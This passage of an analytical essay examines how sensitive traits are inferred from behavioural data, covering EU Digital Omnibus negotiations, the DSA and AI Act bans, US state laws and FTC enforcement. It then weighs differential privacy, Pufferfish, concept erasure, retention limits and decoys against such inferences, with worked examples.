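The Commission dropped the change before publishing the package on 19 November (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). Skadden's *Commission Proposes Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules* (2025), written for companies, instead lists the court's broad interpretation among the problems the package does not solve.

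Other parts of the proposal still matter for inferences. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes four of them:

- Data would not be personal for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if someone else could.
- Special category data could remain in an AI system's training data if the developer didn't seek it and removing it would take disproportionate effort.
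- A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision instead.
- A company could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if it can show that the person is abusing the right for purposes unrelated to data protection.

The first change could have taken many behavioural records outside the GDPR. noyb gives the example of Grindr, which passed users' advertising IDs to thousands of companies that did not have the users' names. Each company could have argued that it could not identify anyone, although a sequence of locations often reveals who a person is. noyb also points out that people would need access to the data to prove that they have a right of access.

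The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) argues in *Beyond Simplification* that the new exceptions would weaken protection for "explicit and inferred sensitive data", and that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit. Kennedys says the change to the rules on automated decisions is a clarification that leaves the basic prohibition intact. EDRi's concern seems justified for contracts, though, since a lender's case for automating loan decisions would no longer fail merely because its staff could assess the loans.

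In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition of personal data. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) quotes the supervisor as saying that the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that both bodies welcomed a clearer rule on abusive access requests but wanted it to depend on abusive intent. People may have good reasons for requesting their data that are unrelated to data protection, such as gathering evidence of discrimination.

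The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, then removed several of the disputed changes, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) acknowledged in March. A draft in the Council's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) also clarified that the exception for leftover sensitive data does not apply if the developer needs that data for its purpose. A bank could use the exception if a few payments to clinics remained in its training data, but a company could not use it to train a model to detect pregnancy.

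In June 2026 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank whose members include large technology companies, again asked for a narrower Article 9. Its *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) proposes that special protection depend on "actual use, intent, and risk of harm" rather than on the mere presence of sensitive attributes. On the same day, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was giving more power to interpret the law to regulators whose broad readings had made reform necessary.

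The Council's position, agreed on 21 October 2026, leaves the definition of personal data unchanged. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, it achieves part of the Commission's aim through a new article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify anyone, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who can. A company that processes data on another's behalf would always remain bound by the GDPR, so a retailer couldn't avoid the rules by hiring a contractor to score its customers under code numbers. However, an independent buyer of the coded records might be able to calculate the same scores outside the GDPR.

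The Council would also state explicitly that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb argues that this would make processing personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen disagrees because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The wording supports Cornelißen, but courts could take a separate article on AI as a sign that the balance should usually favour companies.

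None of this is law yet. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have tabled to the privacy rules, so the narrower Article 9 could still return. Until the institutions agree, the court's three judgments apply in full.

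### Targeted adverts and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws ban particular uses of inferences outright. One of them, the Digital Services Act, prohibits online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user consents. Campaigners complained that the subject of a LinkedIn group could reveal a member's politics or sexual orientation, and the European Commission asked the company for information. After this, in 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by group membership.

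The Digital Services Act's ban on targeting ads by profiling people with special category data uses the GDPR's definition of that data, so its scope depends on how courts interpret Article 9 of the GDPR. If a history of clicks is special category data because a model could infer religion from it, much targeted advertising on platforms is unlawful. The ban applies only to platforms that publish other people's content or offers, and it exempts the smallest ones. It does not cover a retailer that sends pregnancy coupons to its own customers, although the GDPR still applies.

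The EU's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of inference since February 2025. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions for labelling datasets and for some police work. This second ban does not include health, age or gender, so it does not cover a model that detects pregnancy from someone's walk.

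Both bans depend on biometric data, which the Act defines as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's definition, this one doesn't require the data to identify anyone. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the emotion ban applies to an employer's software that infers stress from the rhythm of a worker's keystrokes, because that rhythm is a measurement of how the worker's body behaves. The ban doesn't apply if the software infers stress from the words in the worker's emails, since it is then analysing what the person wrote.

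The same keyboard log can support both inferences, and the emails may well be more revealing. Clicks would usually count as content too, because they record what someone chose. The speed and steadiness of a mouse movement seem more like typing rhythm. Alipay's record of which button a user pressed in each half-second falls between the two, and it is unclear how a court would classify it. The Act therefore offers little protection against most of the inferences described earlier from purchases, app use and chats.

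Emotion recognition and biometric sorting systems that are not banned are mostly "high-risk" under the Act, as are systems that assess creditworthiness. Their developers and users will have additional duties, such as testing and oversight, but a separate part of the Omnibus has delayed these until December 2027, according to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That part took effect in July 2026. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, it also gives companies a wider legal basis for using sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This should ease the conflict between protecting privacy and testing AI systems for discrimination.

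### State laws and the FTC in the United States

Some American states regulate inferences more explicitly than the GDPR does. California's privacy law lists inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, health-related predispositions or similar traits. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that when consumers ask for their data, a business must include these inferences, even those it made itself from public records. The business doesn't have to disclose its algorithm.

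California also lets people limit how businesses use sensitive information about them, such as their health, religion or precise location. But this right applies only if a business collects the information to infer characteristics about the consumer. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership wants a similar test for the EU.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, protects health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. Under the state attorney general's guidance, which uses the Target case as an example, a pregnancy score is protected even though it comes from ordinary purchases. The purchase records themselves are protected only if the company processes them to link a customer to a health condition. Companies generally need consent to collect protected data unless they need it to provide a service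 the consumer requested. They need a separate signed authorisation to sell it, and consumers can sue companies that break these rules.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has acted against brokers one at a time. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which supplied several government agencies, of collecting more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones. The company allegedly drew virtual boundaries around medical events and places of worship, listed who had been there, and sold inferences about people's health decisions, politics and religion. The FTC treated the sale of these inferences as a separate unfair practice.

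Its order, which became final in January 2025, prohibits the two companies from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and union offices. It also required them to delete their older location data, with some exceptions. But the order allows some sales for national security and law enforcement, and it binds only these companies. The ban covers only data about visits to listed places, so it would not stop someone from inferring an illness from a gap in the record or from a person's routine elsewhere.

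### Whether to regulate the data, the inference or the use

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed regulating the inference itself in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). At that time the EU court had given people few rights over what others conclude about them. For inferences that could damage someone's privacy or reputation, are hard to verify and lead to important decisions, a company would have to justify in advance:

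- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could later challenge an inference as unreasonable. This would help the customer with an 11% score, who can't prove it false but could argue that a shop should not estimate it. It would also require companies to publish or at least hold the error rates that are missing from many of the systems described earlier. Deciding what is "acceptable" is difficult. Statisticians can check the third condition, but the first two require a moral judgment, and regulators in different countries may disagree about it.

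In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argued that the categories of sensitive data are arbitrary and that the law should instead be based on how companies use data and what harm or risk results. A home address, for example, is on no list of sensitive data, but it can be deadly in the hands of a violent former partner. His October 2026 essay adds that AI creates a dilemma for privacy law. If the law ignores inferences, companies can learn sensitive facts from ordinary data, but if it covers all data that could reveal those facts, it becomes nearly impossible to identify data that is not sensitive.

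He also argues that inference makes consent meaningless, because people can't agree to conclusions that even the company doesn't foresee. This is convincing, but he overstates the GDPR's reliance on consent when he describes the law as requiring people to opt in. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing ordinary data.

The evidence supports Solove's view that a broad reading could cover nearly all personal data. Researchers have predicted diabetes from step counts alone, so every phone that counts steps could be holding health data. A rule that broad is hard to enforce, and companies might respond with more consent forms that few people read. The data it covers would also change as prediction methods improve, since a harmless record could become sensitive when someone publishes a better model.

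But a rule based on use has its own gaps. Under Washington's approach, a retailer can keep years of purchase records without special protection as long as it doesn't look for health conditions. Those records can still reveal health conditions if the retailer later decides to look for them, is hacked or receives a demand from the police. An intent requirement would also fail to cover an advertising optimiser that learns to treat groups differently without anyone intending it. And harm is difficult to prove when the person doesn't know that anything has happened, as when they are never shown an advert.

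The two approaches can be combined. A law could treat any deliberate inference of a sensitive attribute as sensitive, whatever data it came from, and prohibit the most harmful uses regardless of intent. If nobody has yet inferred anything from raw records, the law could limit how long companies keep them and who may receive them, without requiring explicit consent for every ordinary purchase. This would protect people less than the court's broadest wording, but regulators would have a better chance of enforcing it.

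## Technical protections and what they can guarantee

Technical protections try to limit what companies are able to infer, in addition to the limits that data-protection law sets on what they may infer. A protection can act on the record of a person's behaviour, on the statistics and models that a company derives from many records, or on the use of a model to score a person. Differential privacy has the strongest mathematical guarantee, but it mainly protects the people whose records go into a statistic or model, and does little for someone a company later scores using that statistic or model.

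### What differential privacy guarantees

A differentially private procedure adds randomness to its answers, so that no answer depends much on any one person's record. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the definition. For a random procedure K, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

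Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a person's participation can make any result at most 10.5% more likely, whatever else an attacker knows.

Suppose a shop's baby registry has 2,000 pregnant members, of whom 600 bought unscented lotion in the past month. Adding or removing one woman's data changes that count by at most one. The shop can meet the definition by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution. This distribution is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero. At ε = 0.1 the average error is 10, so the shop might report 609 instead of 600. Nobody can tell from this figure whether a particular member bought lotion.

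The shop can still estimate from the noisy count that about 30% of pregnant customers buy lotion. Using 609 instead of 600 in the earlier calculation still gives an 11% probability that a customer who buys lotion is pregnant.

Dwork explains this limit with the example of Mary, a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They rise whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation. Differential privacy is meant to prevent only harm that comes from participation. The finding is the purpose of the study, and it may also help Mary by persuading her to stop smoking.

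### Is it a privacy violation to apply a pattern to a person?

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that an inference like the one about Mary does not violate anyone's privacy. They were responding to a study of the US Census Bureau's move to differential privacy. That study predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the newly protected census data as with the older data, and the study concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

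Bun and colleagues replied that the method had worked as intended. The predictor describes how names, places and ethnicity are related in a population, and its prediction for a woman changes if she moves house or changes her name. They wrote that to call such an inference a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to any test that compares what an attacker believes about someone before and after a release. Such a test would treat the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a breach of every smoker's privacy.

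Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, takes the opposite view. He defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, if this could lead to unequal treatment. He also uses the smoking example. The correlation between smoking and cancer describes a population, so treating Alice as a likely cancer patient because she smokes is a bet on a single case. He calls this step from population to individual the "prediction gap", and he doesn't think an accurate prediction excuses it.

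Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers another way to judge the Target case. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses the case as an example of an analyst deriving one type of information from another. A customer expects the shop to know what she bought, but her pregnancy is a different type of information, and existing norms may not allow a department store to receive it.

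These views lead to different conclusions about a customer who never joined the baby registry. Differential privacy does not protect her, because the shop learned the pattern from other women and applied it to purchase records it already held. Bun and colleagues' argument implies that the resulting score does not violate her privacy, although it might still be unfair or illegal. Mühlhoff would call it a violation if the score could lead the shop to treat her differently and she either didn't know about it or didn't want it. Nissenbaum would ask whether it is appropriate for a shop to receive information about a pregnancy.

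The analogy with smoking is too weak here to support Bun and colleagues' argument. Smokers know what their habit implies, but few customers could guess what 25 ordinary products reveal together. The shop also stores the score under the customer's ID and acts on it. The score is still about her, even though it would change if she bought different things.

But Mühlhoff's definition is too broad. It would cover hospital software that detects a dangerous infection in an unconscious patient, since the patient doesn't know about the prediction and doctors will treat her differently because of it. Contextual integrity better distinguishes the hospital from a department store, because a hospital is an appropriate recipient of health information and a store usually isn't. However, applying it requires knowing what type of information is flowing. Nissenbaum concedes that its norms don't apply at all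 to raw data with no apparent meaning, such as mouse clicks. They probably don't apply to an embedding that nobody has yet probed, either.

Not all computer scientists agree with Bun and colleagues. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang assume that accurate reasoning from other people's records could disclose private information, and they investigate how much of this disclosure differentially private answers allow.

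*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) proposes a middle position, in which the social context guides the choice of ε. This helps decide how much protection registry members should have, but it can't protect the other customers. To hide the lotion pattern, the shop would need an average error of several hundred on a count of 600, which would make the count useless for any other purpose. Even with that much noise, a registry ten times larger would reveal the pattern again.

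The mathematics of differential privacy is not in dispute, but a company can truthfully advertise differential privacy and still give every customer a pregnancy score. Mühlhoff goes further in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*. He calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists" because a promise of anonymity makes people more willing to supply the data that predictive models need. He also suspects that companies promote differential privacy for this reason, but his main argument doesn't depend on their motives.

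### Why sequences are harder to protect

Dwork warns that privacy loss accumulates over repeated analyses. Suppose the shop publishes its lotion count every week with ε = 0.1, and the same women stay in the registry all year. By the simplest accounting, the 52 values of ε add up to 5.2. A woman's participation could make some series of results up to 181 times as likely, compared with 1.105 times for a single release. To keep the total for the year at 0.1, the shop would have to add enough noise to change each count of about 600 by an average of 520.

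The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Event-level protection hides whether a single purchase is in the data, while user-level protection hides a customer's whole history. If a company protects each purchase with ε = 0.1, the limit for a pattern of 25 purchases is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, which allows a twelvefold change in the probability of a result. Event-level protection is therefore poorly suited to hiding a pregnancy, which shows in the pattern of purchases rather than in a single one.

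Event-level protection can also fail when events depend on each other. Suppose a phone logs its owner's position every minute, and an app publishes how many minutes she spent at a dialysis clinic that week. Event-level protection with ε = 1 adds an average error of about one minute. This would be enough if the minutes were unrelated, but a session lasts about four hours, so a week with three sessions has about 720 clinic minutes and a week without any has none. Anyone who sees a figure close to 720 and knows her appointment times can conclude that she was at the clinic at those times. To hide the entire week at the same ε, the app would need an average error of 10,080 minutes, the length of the week.

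Protecting each release separately therefore isn't enough, as the tourist's movements in Washington showed.

### Pufferfish privacy and the Markov Quilt mechanism

Pufferfish privacy is a generalisation of differential privacy that takes such dependence into account. Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, apply it to records of one person's physical activity. Whoever designs the protection has to specify:

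- the secrets, such as what the person was doing at each moment
- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as "walking at 10:30" and "sitting at 10:30"
- a set of plausible models of how the data arise, such as a range of Markov chains that describe how people switch between activities.

For every pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ, every plausible model θ and every output, the procedure must satisfy:

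e^(−ε) ≤ P(output | sᵢ, θ) / P(output | sⱼ, θ) ≤ e^ε

This ratio is a likelihood ratio like those in the shop example, so an output can multiply an attacker's odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts with a probability of 2% can reach at most 5.3%. Differential privacy is the special case in which the secrets are individuals' records and each person's data are independent of everyone else's.

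Song and colleagues' Markov Quilt mechanism relies on the fact that events far apart in time are often almost independent. To hide one reading, it looks for other readings that separate it from the distant part of the record. These form the "quilt". The noise then has to cover only the readings inside the quilt, plus a correction for what the quilt itself gives away:

noise = number of readings inside the quilt / (ε − influence of the hidden reading on the quilt)

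The influence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the hidden reading can change the probability of the values in the quilt. The formula gives the average size of the noise for a count that changes by at most one when one reading changes.

Song and colleagues give an example with three successive readings, each with two possible values. Suppose these are sitting and walking. The person starts out sitting with probability 0.8. After sitting, she walks next with probability 0.1, and after walking, she goes on walking with probability 0.6. To hide the middle reading with ε = 10, the mechanism compares these options:

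| Quilt | Readings inside | Influence | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3/10 = 0.300 |
| First or third reading | 2 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 2/8.21 ≈ 0.244 |
| First and third readings | 1 | ln 36 ≈ 3.58 | 1/6.42 ≈ 0.156 |

The 6 is 0.6/0.1, because walking in the third reading is six times as likely after walking as after sitting. The mechanism uses the last option, which needs about half as much noise as protecting all three readings together. The first and third readings need even less noise, so 0.156 is enough for the whole record.

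An ε of 10 keeps the example simple but gives almost no protection, because it lets the odds change by a factor of 22,000. With ε = 1, the adjacent readings have too much influence to serve as a quilt, and the mechanism doesn't reduce the noise on such a short record. It works much better on long records. With 100 readings, the same probabilities and ε = 1, the best quilt for a reading in the middle is the pair of readings five steps before and after it. The formula then gives a noise level of about 13, compared with 100 for protecting the entire record. With 1,000 readings, the noise level is still about 13.

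Pufferfish's guarantee depends on the assumed models. If the designer assumes that people change activity quickly, someone who sits still for hours gets less protection than promised. Song and colleagues prove that the loss of protection is small if the attacker's model is close to an assumed one, but over hundreds of readings, small differences in probabilities can add up to a large gap between the models. Pufferfish guarantees also don't always combine predictably across releases. Under certain conditions, the Markov Quilt mechanism's guarantees do, and their ε values add up as in differential privacy.

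Even when the mechanism works perfectly, the published total can reveal a trait. If someone was walking in 200 of 1,000 readings, noise of 13 hides what she was doing at any particular moment, but the total still shows roughly how active she was. Step counts can predict diabetes. A designer could choose to protect diabetes status instead, but would then have to add noise to every statistic related to it. These protections don't restrict a company that holds the raw readings.

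### Hiding an attribute in an embedding

Companies that store or share embeddings can try to remove an attribute before anyone fits a probe. One method, adversarial training, does this while the network is still learning. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the embedding, and the main network learns to do its own task while making the adversary fail:

loss of the main network = loss on its task − λ × loss of the adversary

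The constant λ determines how much accuracy the main network loses in order to hide the attribute. Even if this adversary can't recover the attribute, a different probe trained later may still be able to.

Concept erasure changes embeddings after training. One method, LEACE, alters them as little as possible while making their average the same for people with and without the attribute. No linear probe can then predict the attribute better than giving everyone the same score would, at least on the data used to fit the eraser.

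*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how much can remain. The study used embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are closely related, since 39% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a tube, compared with 1% of the others.

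After erasure, an attacker could still detect the tube when He and colleagues compared only images with the same diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. This is conditional leakage, information about the attribute beyond what the permitted task reveals. Two other tests made the erasure seem successful. A linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and a stronger attack on new images reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

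A shop example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose one number in an embedding averages 10 points higher for customers who will buy baby products, and that 80% of pregnant customers and 20% of others will buy them. Pregnant customers then average 6 points more than other customers. If erasure makes the two averages equal but keeps the 10-point difference that predicts purchases, pregnant customers must score 6 points lower than other customers *with the same purchases*. Anyone who knows who bought baby products can use that difference to help infer who is pregnant. He et al. prove that this conflict arises whenever the task and the attribute are related and the embedding remains useful to linear models.

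Erasure also made the embeddings less useful. The AUROC of a linear probe for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, although that of a small neural network fell by only about 0.02. A variant proposed by He and colleagues removes differences within each diagnosis instead of overall. It kept the linear probe at 0.865 and leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis (0.767). By design, it leaves in place whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube, much as differential privacy permits the conclusion about Mary. Another method, which other researchers had proposed for medical embeddings, increased the conditional leakage.

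The researchers also tested 85 pairs of attributes in a large set of face images. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage, depending on the network. These data are images rather than behavioural sequences. The hospital test also used only one pair of attributes, with few examples of a tube without a collapsed lung. The proof applies to embeddings of any kind, but the amount of leakage from purchases or movements could be quite different.

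A company can also remove identifying details before it computes the embedding. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tested this on film descriptions. Recommendation services sometimes share embeddings of these descriptions because people can't read them. An attacker with publicly available film titles and the same language model could often work out which film each embedding described. Identifying the films can threaten users' privacy because a few known ratings can be enough to find a person's full history. Rewriting the descriptions without titles, actors or other names largely defeated this attack, but an attacker with plot summaries still had some success. The rewritten descriptions also made the recommendations worse.

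### Shorter retention, coarser times and on-device processing

Deleting old records limits how much evidence a company can accumulate about a person. In the earlier example of a fixed trait, the shop could identify most customers with the trait from a year of purchases, but very few from eight weeks. However, the shop could keep that advantage without keeping the purchases, by updating each customer's odds of having the trait every week and storing only that number. A retention limit therefore has to cover scores and embeddings as well as raw records.

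A short retention period does less to prevent someone from inferring a current state such as pregnancy, because most of the evidence comes from recent purchases. But if the early records have been deleted in time, it does stop anyone from using later purchases to work out that a customer was pregnant two years ago.

Coarser timestamps remove evidence contained in the timing and order of events. They work well against inferences that depend on timing, since a daily electricity total doesn't show when a home was empty. They also help protect some traits, such as gender, which was harder to predict in the German step-count study from summaries of fixed periods than from individual bouts of walking. But age could be predicted nearly as well from the summaries, and most of what Alipay's records revealed came from totals. Removing the times from a list of medicines would not hide the illness either,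 because the medicines themselves indicate it.

On-device processing keeps the record on the user's device instead of sending it to a company. In federated learning, for example, each phone trains a shared model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the model. The company never collects the raw histories, so it can't search them later, lose them to hackers or hand them to the police. But the model can still memorise individual routes, and the company can still use it to make predictions about anyone. Mühlhoff criticises federated learning for this reason. The company could also run a model that predicts pregnancy on the phone and use the result to choose an advert. If the customer clicks on it, the advertiser may learn the result without seeing her purchases.

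### Decoys and private retrieval

Adding noise or false activity weakens the link between what a person does and what the record shows. Suppose an app adds the shop's signal at random to 20% of every customer's weeks. The signal then appears in 44% of weeks for customers with the trait, up from 30%, and in 28% for the others, up from 10%. The evidence for a typical customer with the trait falls from 0.154 to 0.058 nats a week. The shop needs about 67 weeks instead of 25 to reach even odds, so the false signals delay the inference but don't prevent it.

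This calculation assumes that everyone uses decoys and that the shop adjusts its model. If only one customer uses them, she may make things worse for herself. Suppose she doesn't have the trait, and the shop still expects customers without it to show the signal in 10% of weeks. The false entries will typically push the shop's estimate of the probability that she has the trait past 50% after about 31 weeks.

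Noise added to sensor data is also easier to remove than it looks. A phone left on a table all night stays in one position, so an attacker can recover that position by averaging hundreds of noisy readings. Hanisch and colleagues surveyed 101 studies of ways to anonymise behavioural data, and warn that attackers can use such dependence between readings to reconstruct the original data. They also found that evaluations generally assume a weak attacker, so the published results probably overstate the protection.

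In theory, a carefully chosen decoy can hide a trait completely. Private information retrieval lets someone download an item without revealing which one. With a single database, the only way to guarantee this perfectly is to download everything. Samy, Attia and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-variable Private Information Retrieval*, aim to hide only what the choice implies about a trait, which can require downloading much less data.

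In their example, a service offers three films and wants to know whether Alice leans towards the blue or the red party. Suppose 10% of the people who choose film 1 lean blue, as do 90% of those who choose film 2 and 50% of those who choose film 3. If all three films are equally popular, half of all viewers lean blue. When Alice wants film 3, she can request it alone, because the service's estimate that she leans blue stays at 50%. When she wants film 1 or film 2, she requests both. The service can't tell which one she wanted, so its estimate is still (10% + 90%)/2 = 50%. On average she downloads 5/3 films instead of all three.

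This prevents each request from revealing anything about her politics, so the service has no evidence to accumulate. But the scheme requires a correct, public table of what each film implies, and it assumes all films are equally popular. If film 2 were three times as popular as each of the others, 66% of all viewers would lean blue. A request for film 3 would then lower the estimate for Alice to 50%, and a request for the pair would raise it to 70%. The scheme also saves nothing when the patterns for the films are all mathematically independent, although this is unlikely in a large catalogue when the trait has only a few possible values.

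Samy and colleagues' method hides only the trait its designer chose, so a pair of films balanced to hide Alice's politics could still reveal her religion. The method also requires that the service not see what Alice does after the download, because that could reveal which film she watched.

### Limits on labels and probes

A company can also control who may connect an embedding to known attributes, which is the step that identifies sensitive traits from its numbers. The retailer could keep its baby registry separate from its purchase records, forbid employees to train new probes without approval and log every probe they run. For uses of data that linear erasure can't protect against, He and colleagues recommend similar controls, such as access restrictions and contractual limits on how recipients use it.

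Such controls work best against methods that need many labelled examples, which one curious employee couldn't easily collect. But an outsider who obtains the embeddings may have labels from elsewhere. In He and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is a hospital that knows which of its own patients had a chest tube and uses those patients as examples to find others. A language model that can read the original record needs no labelled customers. Removing what people say about themselves does not prevent such a model from inferring traits, as the ChatGPT histories showed.

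An advertising system can learn to treat pregnant customers differently without labelling them as pregnant, so limits on labels don't prevent this. Limits that cover ethnicity or disability can also prevent a company from testing its systems for discrimination, so auditors need an exception.

These controls last only as long as the company enforces them, unlike the noise in a differentially private count. A new owner or a change of policy can remove them in a day, and the embeddings will still contain all the information.
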